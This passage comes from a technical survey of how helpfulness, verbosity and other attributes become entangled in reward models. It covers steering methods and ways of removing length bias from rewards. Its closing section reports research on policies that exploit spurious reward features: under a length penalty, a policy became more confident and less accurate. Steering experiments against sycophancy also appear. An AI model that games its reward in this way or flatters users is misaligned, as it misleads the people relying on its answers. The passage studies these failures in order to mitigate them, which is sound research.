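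That figure probably overstates how much the attribute that was meant to stay fixed moved. Each request was for changes to three of the four attributes, and changing those three in the wrong proportions also counts as sideways movement. If a user asked for equal increases in three attributes and the model raised only one of them, orthogonality would be 0.82 even if the fourth did not change.

Changing the prompt, such as telling the model not to alter anything else, didn't help, but generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target did. The models could therefore often produce the requested combination, which counts against strict entanglement, but they didn't do so reliably. Reinforcement learning on reading difficulty and formality alone worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 rewrites, but some side effects remained.

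### Steering with labels

Nvidia's SteerLM method, the one used in the label ablation, has four main steps:

1. **Predict attributes.** Train a regression model on human ratings.
2. **Label data.** Use that model to predict the attributes of every answer in a larger set of conversations.
3. **Train on the labelled answers.** Teach a language model to write each answer when given the prompt and the answer's labels.
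4. **Request levels.** Give the trained model a new prompt with the labels you want.

For the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to predict the labels and trained the 70-billion-parameter version on them. They skipped an optional round in which the model trains on its own answers, because it added little.

Including every label in the input can help a model change one attribute without moving the others. In HelpSteer, each extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 more points of helpfulness. If that relationship is linear, a model trained with only a verbosity label should write answers about 1.1 points more helpful when verbosity is set to 4 than when it is set to 0. If the input also includes a helpfulness label, the model can learn how verbose and terse answers differ when they are equally helpful. This works only if the labels are accurate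 and the data contain enough answers of each kind.

Raising the verbosity label increased average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity label increased the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1, according to a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. The complexity effect is small, since removing only the correctness label in the label ablation increased the reading level by 0.3 grades, more than half as much as raising the complexity label did.

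Wang and colleagues measure helpfulness, truthfulness, coherence, reading level and length in their main comparisons, but they report only one of these for each attribute they steer, so they don't show what else changed. The longer answers may also have been harder to read or less accurate, and the more complex answers may have been longer.

The sample answers suggest that the complexity label changes content as well as vocabulary. When asked what gravity is, the model mentions planets and tides at low complexity and the curvature of spacetime at high complexity.

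### Requests that are rare in the data

SteerLM's training doesn't check whether new answers have the levels requested. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with SteerLM 2.0, which starts from Bayes' rule:

P(y|a, x) ∝ P(a|x, y) · P(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and a is the requested ratings. P(y|x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes y, and P(a|x, y) is the probability that y would receive the requested ratings. The ideal policy is proportional to the product of the two.

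The reward model predicts one number per attribute, so Wang and colleagues turn each prediction into a probability distribution centred on that number. If the five rating levels divide the scale evenly, an answer with a predicted correctness of 3 has about a 30% chance of counting as a 4, and an answer with a predicted verbosity of 2 has a 0.06% chance of counting as a 0.

Now suppose a user requests a correctness of 4 and a verbosity of 0 for a question that models usually answer at length. These numbers are invented:

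| Kind of answer | Share before steering | Chance of the requested ratings | Share under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wordy | 90% | 0.001 | 14% |
| Wrong and terse | 9% | 0.03 | 41% |
| Correct and terse | 1% | 0.3 | 45% |

The formula makes correct, terse answers 45 times as common. But it also raises the share of wrong answers from 9% to 41%, even though the user asked for the highest correctness. Wrong, terse answers were originally nine times as common as correct, terse ones, and the reward model still gives them some chance of having the requested ratings. If that chance were 0.003, their share would drop to 6%. Steering toward a rare combination therefore requires a very accurate reward model, but the reward model was also trained on few examples of that combination.

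Training adds another difficulty because it works from samples. The original SteerLM model writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Each answer's weight is its value under the formula divided by its probability under that model. If only 1% of the samples are correct and terse, about 90% of prompts will have none. The weights for each prompt still add up to 1, so training favours whichever answers come closest to the request. In the example, if the samples followed the shares in the second column, each wrong, terse answer would get 30 times the weight of a correct, wordy one. The SteerLM model receives the requested labels and should do better than that, but it learned from data in which the combination was rare.

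Wang and colleagues didn't test such requests. They trained SteerLM 2.0 for a single combination, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 with the original SteerLM to 8.28, and TruthfulQA stayed at 0.59. These results show that the method can slightly improve answers at one setting, but not that it can change one attribute without moving the others.

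The default in 2023 was 4 for all five attributes, so the 2s for complexity and verbosity were new. HelpSteer2's answers are longer and more complex than HelpSteer's, so a 4 on either attribute now means a longer or more complex answer, and Wang and colleagues found that 2 gave better answers. Even at 2, the original SteerLM method produced answers averaging 1,444 characters, compared with 1,193 at the old setting of 4. The base model and training conversations had also changed, but a verbosity level clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed length.

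### Choosing answers to match a profile

Developers can also steer a reward model or an AI judge by telling it what a user prefers. It only chooses between existing answers, so it doesn't need to produce a rare combination of attributes.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built such a test from 500 pairs in HelpSteer2. A target gives a level for some or all of the five attributes, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 targets that set all five. The correct choice is the answer whose human ratings are closer to the target in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. For the two answers about religious comments in Nvidia's guidelines, three targets give these distances:

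| Helpfulness, correctness and coherence | Complexity and verbosity | Distance of "No" | Distance of the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The second and third targets are Nvidia's new and old SteerLM defaults. Both favour the sentence over "No", although "No" is more helpful under the guidelines. A request for a particular style can therefore outweigh a difference in helpfulness.

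Adams and colleagues compared two ways of steering a language model's choice between two answers. One describes the target in the prompt and lets the model choose. The other, few-shot comparative regression, shows the model at least five rated examples and has it score both answers on each attribute. A formula then picks the answer closer to the target. Random guessing would be right half the time.

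| Model | Target described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

In tests with the smaller models, describing the target did no better than guessing when the target included all five attributes. Adams and colleagues suspect that correlations between HelpSteer2's attributes caused this. Ordinary reward models, which ignore the target, tended to favour answers with high ratings on every attribute.

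An accuracy of 68.4% doesn't show that the model can tell all five attributes apart, because the score isn't broken down by attribute. Some targets are also poor tests of this. If a target asks for a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 0, an answer rated 2 on both is closer to it than one rated 4 on both, so the correct choice is a mediocre answer even though the target describes one that is helpful but wrong.

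### When a user's preferences compete

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges could follow a user's values and style preferences together. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 24 prompts, taking opposite sides on a question of values, such as the importance of family, then rewrote them to vary in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Some pairs differ only in style. In others, the answers take different stances, and the user's style preferences may favour either answer or neither.

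Ghate and colleagues combined 18 sets of values, drawn from the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Given a user's full profile, which has about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best of six models chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given the relevant preferences. Still, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the relevant preferences in a long profile.

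The conflict cases are more informative about entanglement. In these cases, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which mattered more. All six models chose the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A significant preference for style remained when the profile had four statements of each kind, so style's small share of the original profile doesn't fully explain the result.

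Neither choice is strictly an error when the user hasn't set a priority, though many people would care more about an answer's stance than its wordiness. Without a profile, five of the six models leaned towards verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. A request for concise answers therefore has to overcome an existing preference in most of these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

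### Steering inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Researchers usually find an attribute's direction by subtracting average activations, as Fein and colleagues did for length in reward models. They then add the resulting vector, v, to each activation, h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and strong steering can make the text less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence scores averaged 49.3 with activation steering and about 88 with prompting.

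Steering several attributes at once is harder because their vectors can interfere. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the "concise" and "expert" directions in a small Llama model. If both vectors have length 1, adding them together reduces the push towards each attribute from 1 to 0.55.

ORBIT instead puts all the requested directions into one small subspace and rotates the part of the activation that lies inside it. The rotation preserves the activation's length and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. ORBIT also skips tokens whose activations already point towards the requested attributes.

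Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on 500 HelpSteer prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They steered the model to be more helpful, more coherent and less verbose, and GPT-4o scored the answers using Nvidia's rating definitions. MSRS and MAT-STEER are earlier methods that learn how to combine the attributes.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
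| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT reduced verbosity by 0.2 points without reducing helpfulness or coherence. The effect is modest, and ORBIT also pushed helpfulness and coherence upwards, which may have hidden losses that steering verbosity alone would cause. Ghasemi and colleagues didn't score correctness or complexity, so we don't know whether the shorter answers left out facts or used simpler language. MAT-STEER was meant to make answers more concise but made them wordier.

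Attributes that naturally go together are much easier to steer in combination. On a different set of prompts, ORBIT raised the "casual" score from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 while reducing the "expert" score from 7.3 to 1.4, though coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. When the target was both concise and expert, the concise score rose only from 5.8 to 6.4 and the expert score only from 7.5 to 7.7.

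### Separate directions can still have side effects

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove interference between traits by giving each trait its own coordinate. Their method describes an activation by its coordinate along each trait's vector, then sets each coordinate to the requested level. Changing one coordinate leaves the others fixed, even if the original vectors overlap.

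One of their tests tried to make a model less sycophantic but warmer:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, by adding vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, with separate coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy alone cut warmth by 35 points. Using separate coordinates recovered about half of that loss, but the answers were still less warm than before steering, even though the request was for more warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that interference remains. Their data contained very few examples that were warm without being sycophantic, which was the combination requested, so the method had little to learn from. They didn't test the method on HelpSteer's attributes.

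The geometry of steering vectors also predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three open models and measured the effect of each on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

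Steering one attribute can affect a second differently than steering the second affects the first. Similarity between the two can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs like this.

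Steering many different behaviours made answers either more elaborate or terser, and this single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the significant effects, so the pattern isn't just longer answers scoring higher on everything. It does suggest that anyone who steers another attribute should also check verbosity.

### Which attributes have separated

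The evidence that an attribute can be steered with little effect on helpfulness or coherence is strongest for verbosity. Besides the ORBIT result, one of Tsoi and Dönmez's weighted training runs made answers much shorter and barely lowered their helpfulness score. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, training on verbosity alone left coherence almost unchanged. All three results rely on AI scoring or on the probabilities of existing answers, and none includes human ratings of the steered answers.

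The SteerLM results show that reading level changes with the requested complexity, but not that length or correctness stays the same. None of these experiments varies correctness while holding helpfulness fixed, which may be impossible for many prompts.

A fuller test would resemble the one by Ong and colleagues, but with HelpSteer's attributes and human raters. Researchers could change one SteerLM label from 0 to 4 with the other four fixed, have people rate all five attributes of the answers, and repeat this for each label. The resulting 25 effects would show how much each label changes its own attribute and the other four. Running the test with the other labels at 4 and again at 2 would show whether attributes can be steered independently only when the combination of labels is common.

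## How can an absorbed attribute be taken out of a reward?

A developer can subtract an unwanted attribute from a reward model's scores, retrain the model so that its scores no longer vary with the attribute, edit its last layer, or add training pairs in which the attribute makes no difference. In tests, all of these have reduced reward models' dependence on length or style. But several are designed to remove all correlation between score and length, which goes too far when good answers really are longer.

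### Subtracting verbosity from the scores

Wang and colleagues correct each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs for verbosity before the gating network combines them:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They choose each multiplier λᵢ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with the verbosity score across the answers in UltraFeedback. They use a rank correlation, which gives no simple formula for λ. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, the multiplier is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score. Here are four invented answers, scored from 0 to 1:

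| Answer | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

The covariance is 0.035 and the variance of verbosity is 0.05, so λ is 0.7. Answer C, which is wordy but not very helpful, drops from third place to last, as intended. But D's lead over B also shrinks, from 0.3 to 0.02.

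The same multiplier then applies to every prompt. Suppose a user asks for a full recipe. A complete one scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity, and one that leaves out the oven temperature scores 0.7 and 0.4. After the correction, the complete recipe scores 0.34 and the incomplete one 0.42. With this multiplier, an answer that is 0.4 points wordier has to be more than 0.28 points more helpful to get the higher reward, even if the user asked for detail.

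The correction takes almost no compute and leaves the network unchanged. But it requires an accurate verbosity output, and those that Zhang and colleagues tested on RM-Bench predicted length poorly.

### Fitting a curve to the length bias

Subtracting a fixed amount per word assumes that the bias grows in a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, drops this assumption. Its method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

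1. Train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network whose only input is an answer's length in tokens, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
3. Continue training the reward model on preference pairs, with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's output. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is refitted as the reward model changes.

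On Anthropic's HH data, the fitted curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it flattened, and in some cases it fell slightly. Invented numbers show why this shape matters. Suppose the bias adds 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and a developer subtracts 0.01 points per token throughout:

| Length in tokens | Bias before | Bias after the straight-line penalty |
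|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The 100-token answer still has an undeserved advantage over the 50-token one, and the 200-token answer now scores an unjustified point below the 100-token one. Using a curve can correct both errors.

However, the small network fits the average relationship between length and reward, whether bias or answer quality causes it. Some of the curve's steep rise below 100 tokens may reflect differences in quality, because a very short answer often leaves something out.

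### Giving length its own output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the separation into the reward model. Two linear outputs share one network, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the loss shapes what each output learns:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch, r_Q is the quality output and r_L is the length output. The term is lowest when the quality output has no correlation with length and the length output correlates perfectly with length. Another term pushes the two outputs' weights to be perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses only r_Q as the reward.

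By contrast, the verbosity output in Nvidia's five-attribute models did not prevent the helpfulness output from also using length. ODIN also requires only a token count instead of verbosity ratings.

With ODIN, the correlation between reward and length on comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Vicuna-7B. At equal answer lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the ODIN policies above those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter also used length penalties and clipped rewards. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies. Chen and colleagues note that the multiplier in a fixed length penalty may be right at the start but not later, because the covariance between reward and length keeps changing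 as the policy's answers change.

A reward model can still favor longer answers when the correlation between its scores and length is near zero. ODIN's scores matched people's choices 82.4% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, and 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so ODIN must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs. That is less than the ordinary model's 78% but more than the 66% for people. The loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, and differences between prompts can cancel out a preference for length that remains within each pair.

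*Bias Fitting* compares both methods with a simple length penalty, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of its test pairs. The "longer answer wins" column is calculated from that figure and the two accuracies.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Longer answer wins | Length-controlled win rate, best of 8 | Average characters |
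|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 68.3% | 638 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 64% | 69.2% | 620 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 71.4% | 512 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 72.6% | 543 |

FiMi-RM scored the longer answer higher about as often as people preferred it, and its overall accuracy was only 0.4 points below the ordinary model's. Matching the overall rate is a reasonable sign, but the model could still score the longer answer higher in the wrong pairs. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared the selected answers with those of the model before preference training, and the gap between FiMi-RM and ODIN was small.

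### Editing the last layer

A developer who downloads a reward model may not have the data and compute to retrain it. Fein and colleagues avoided retraining by removing one length direction from the model's representation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead edit the weights of the final layer. They cover seven attributes (length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use) and choose which ones to correct for each new dataset.

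They first train an encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers in Skywork's preference collection. One number in the encoder's output stands for each attribute. For length, the training signal comes from natural differences in word count and from rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. Next, they compute a vector C, the covariance between the reward model's internal representation and that number, and change the final weights w to:

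w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

If w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 1), then w·C is 4 and C·C is 2. With λ = 1 the new weights are (1, −1), and with λ = 0.5 they are (2, 0). The edit multiplies w·C, the covariance between the reward and the attribute, by 1 − λ. Setting λ to 1 therefore removes the covariance, as ArmoRM's penalty does with Pearson correlation, and setting λ to 0.5 halves the covariance.

Liu and colleagues pick the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. This gives some protection to legitimate attributes, because removing something people care about should lower accuracy. It also protects bias that the raters share, because accuracy is measured against those raters' choices.

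For a new dataset, the method ranks attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs answers and scores for this but no preference labels. The version that combines several edits gave these average accuracies across five reward models:

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM's method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
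| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

A correction that goes too far, leaving a reward model that penalises detail and formatting, could also improve scores on these benchmarks. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the better answer always has the less elaborate style (it is shorter or has less formatting), and in Arena-StyleConflict's pairs, style favours the wrong answer. Results on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, would reveal such a problem. Reinforcement learning with one edited model offers some reassurance. The trained policies gave shorter answers than policies trained with the unedited reward, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated those answers as good or better.

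### Changing one relevant attribute at a time

Crome, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), starts from the attributes that should count, whereas the methods described so far start from the attribute to be removed. A language model lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.

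A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs alone could still teach a preference for length. Crome therefore adds ties. It takes two existing answers, puts them under an unrelated question, and trains the reward model to score them equally. For example, a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked how to change a tyre. If s is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is:

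−½ [ log σ(s) + log σ(−s) ]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Pairing two answers with an unrelated question creates a tie without any rewriting. Creating a tie by paraphrasing requires the rewriter to change the style and leave the content alone, which it often fails to do. But a flexible model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, and keep rewarding it everywhere else.

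Srivastava and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2-9B. They compared Crome with RRM, which also adds answers taken from other prompts:

| Training | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and it did worse than RRM on Chat-Hard. Some of the safety gain may come from information about harmful answers in the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench with a weaker open model as the rewriter and a reward model that compares both answers directly. All the versions with ties were more robust than the version with only the one-attribute rewrites. The method requires generating many answers, and the language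 model's list may leave out something users care about.

### Training on equally good answers

Moya and colleagues collect ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, and label one answer in each pair as preferred at random. They add these pairs to ordinary DPO training without changing the loss function. Because the labels on ties are unrelated to quality or length, any score difference that the policy bases on length raises the loss on average.

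Their equations show how much this helps. Suppose ties make up a share t of the training pairs, and lengths differ as much within ties as within other pairs. The earlier formula for the weight on length then gains one term:

weight on length = (2/β) × (m_L − r·m_Q) / (1 − r² + t/(1 − t))

With r at 0.2555, the weight falls by 26% if ties make up a quarter of the data and by 52% if they make up half. If lengths differ twice as much within the ties, the new term is four times as large, and the weight falls by 59% when ties make up a quarter of the data. The formula holds only for small differences in score and for ties of exactly equal quality.

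*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a July 2026 post by the same researchers, reports results from an early version of the hotel task. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like its training data, but only 64% when the irrelevant details pointed the other way. Adding 30% ties with large differences in those details raised the 64% to 87% and left the 92% unchanged. Ties with small differences raised the 64% to 77%.

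According to the post, tie training doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted attribute. If some of the tied answers differ in tone, training on them reduces the weight on tone, even if nobody suspected a problem. Counterfactual pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, which put the unwanted feature in the rejected answer, work only for features that someone has identified. Tie training still needs someone to judge that two answers are equally good, though. If the judges are biased toward long answers, a long answer that they rate equal to a short one is probably a little worse, and training on that tie preserves some of the bias.

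Since ties with larger differences help more, it makes sense to choose them carefully. This is what *Selective Tie Learning* adds. Moya and colleagues first train a model without ties and record its margin m on each candidate, meaning the difference between the rewards it implicitly gives to two equally good answers. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to:

m · tanh(m/2)

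A tie with a margin of 0 teaches the model nothing, because the model already scores both options equally. A tie with a margin of 3 is about six times as useful as one with a margin of 1. Ranking ties by margin requires only running the model on them. A ranking that also estimates how each tie would change the model's parameters takes more compute, but it did no better on the hotel task and somewhat worse on another.

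In that other task, the safer of two answers was always the right choice, but it usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selecting 500 ties by margin gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for selecting them at random. On the hotel task, 300 ties selected this way did better than 750 random ones. In both tasks the researchers could make ties automatically, by replacing irrelevant hotel details or deleting emojis. They leave open how to build reliable ties from ordinary feedback, where nobody can just delete the verbosity from an answer.

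### What a developer must know in advance

These methods demand different knowledge, and that will often decide which of them a developer can use.

| Method | Must the unwanted attribute be named? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM's penalty | Yes | A working verbosity output and a set of reference answers |
| FiMi-RM and ODIN | Yes | A measure of the attribute, such as a token count, and a new training run |
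| BiasReducer | Yes, from a prepared list | A measure of each attribute and rewrites that change it |
| Crome | No | A list of the attributes that should count, and a rewriter that changes one at a time |
| Tie training | No | Pairs of equally good answers |
| Selective Tie Learning | No | A pool of such pairs and a model already trained without them |

Length is the easiest attribute to remove because a program can count tokens. ODIN's loss would also work with other attributes that a program can measure, such as the number of list items. For vagueness or sycophancy, a developer would first need a model that scores the attribute, and that model could itself be biased.

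### When longer answers deserve higher scores

A reward should be uncorrelated with length only if quality is uncorrelated with length. In the simple case from earlier, quality Q and length L correlate at r. A perfect reward equals Q, so it also correlates with length at r. Removing that correlation turns the reward into Q − rL, which gives the longer of two equally good answers a lower score.

The correction loses more quality as r increases. Picking the best of four answers with the perfect reward improves quality by 1.03 standard deviations. After the correction, the gain falls to 1.00 if r is 0.2555 and to 0.82 if r is 0.6. The same correction would make no sense for correctness, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, because removing everything that correlates with correctness would leave about 12% of the variance in helpfulness.

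Training on ties instead teaches the model that length makes no difference between equally good answers. The reward can still correlate with length across answers of different quality. In the formula for tie training, a model that measures quality perfectly and learns from unbiased raters puts zero weight on length, with or without ties.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found signs of overcorrection in practice. They trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons and divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. "Balanced data" refers to the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried.

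| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

ODIN made far fewer errors on length-neutral pairs, but its errors on length-sensitive pairs more than doubled and its overall accuracy fell by four points. ALBM, the method that Bu and colleagues propose, starts from the same two outputs but keeps the length output. A third output reads only the prompt and produces a multiplier:

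reward = quality score + multiplier(prompt) × length score

An answer with a quality score of 2 and a length score of 1 gets a reward of 2.5 when the multiplier on length is 0.5, and 2 when it is 0. The multiplier can therefore give a long answer some credit for its length when the prompt asks for a simple explanation and none when it asks a factual question. The extra output adds less than 1% to scoring time.

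ALBM was the most accurate of the four, although its correlation with length was the closest to zero. A correlation pooled over all prompts is evidently a poor measure of how well a reward model handles length. A better check is to compare the reward model with people on each kind of prompt. Bu and colleagues did this for four Reddit communities, including ones on baking and legal advice, and found that ALBM's reliance on length followed people's more closely than ODIN's did.

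Because their division of the pairs depends on which answer raters chose, it can't distinguish a pair in which the rater was merely impressed by length from one in which the user needed the detail. ALBM also learns its multiplier from those choices, so if raters overrate long answers to a certain kind of question, ALBM will too.

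## Does suppressing one attribute make the model exploit another?

Correcting a policy so that it stops exploiting one unwanted feature can lead it to exploit another instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and reports an experiment in which a penalty on length made a policy's answers shorter, but the policy also became slightly more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. The paper also proves that tests on existing answers can miss the problem.

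### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another must score more than 4 points higher to earn a better reward. The researchers trained four policies with different random seeds for each of three penalties (λ = 0, 4 and 8).

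They then tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which have no answer options. For TriviaQA, the policy also output a confidence that its answer was correct. The last row of the table shows how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 50% would mean that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

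| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general. At λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with 4 points of the increase coming from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for final accuracy is 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance.

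Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and to reward models' tendency to favour confident answers, which Fein and colleagues found. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change in this experiment. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help test this. If accuracy fell just as far, the penalty alone could explain the drop.

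The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies abandoned it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose.

### How a correction for length can raise confidence

A correction usually removes the link between score and length on a set of existing answers. Training then shifts the policy towards new answers, and features that occur together in its answers tend to change together.

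Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with a variance of 1. The reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 1. As before, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward. With a correlation of ρ, this gives:

shift in confidence = ρ × (weight on length) + (weight on confidence)

The correction sets the weight on length to 0 and leaves the weight on confidence at 0.5.

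| Correlation ρ | Shift in length, before and after correction | Shift in confidence, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| +0.5 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.5 |

When the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, the reward for length exactly cancels the reward for confidence, so removing the reward for length lets confidence rise. When the correlation is +0.5, the same correction reduces the shifts in both length and confidence. The sign of the correlation therefore determines whether correcting one bias makes the other worse or better.

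A penalty that is too large can do more harm. When the correlation is −0.5, a penalty that changes the weight on length from 1 to −1 raises confidence by 1, twice as much as an exact correction would.

A negative correlation between length and confidence is plausible, because models can write longer answers when they are uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues cite research that found this, but they don't report the correlation for their starting model's answers, so we can't use the formula to predict how much confidence should have risen in their experiment.

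### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original to see whether the true reward changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the corrected one changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the true reward once you know the prompt and the other features.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
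|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

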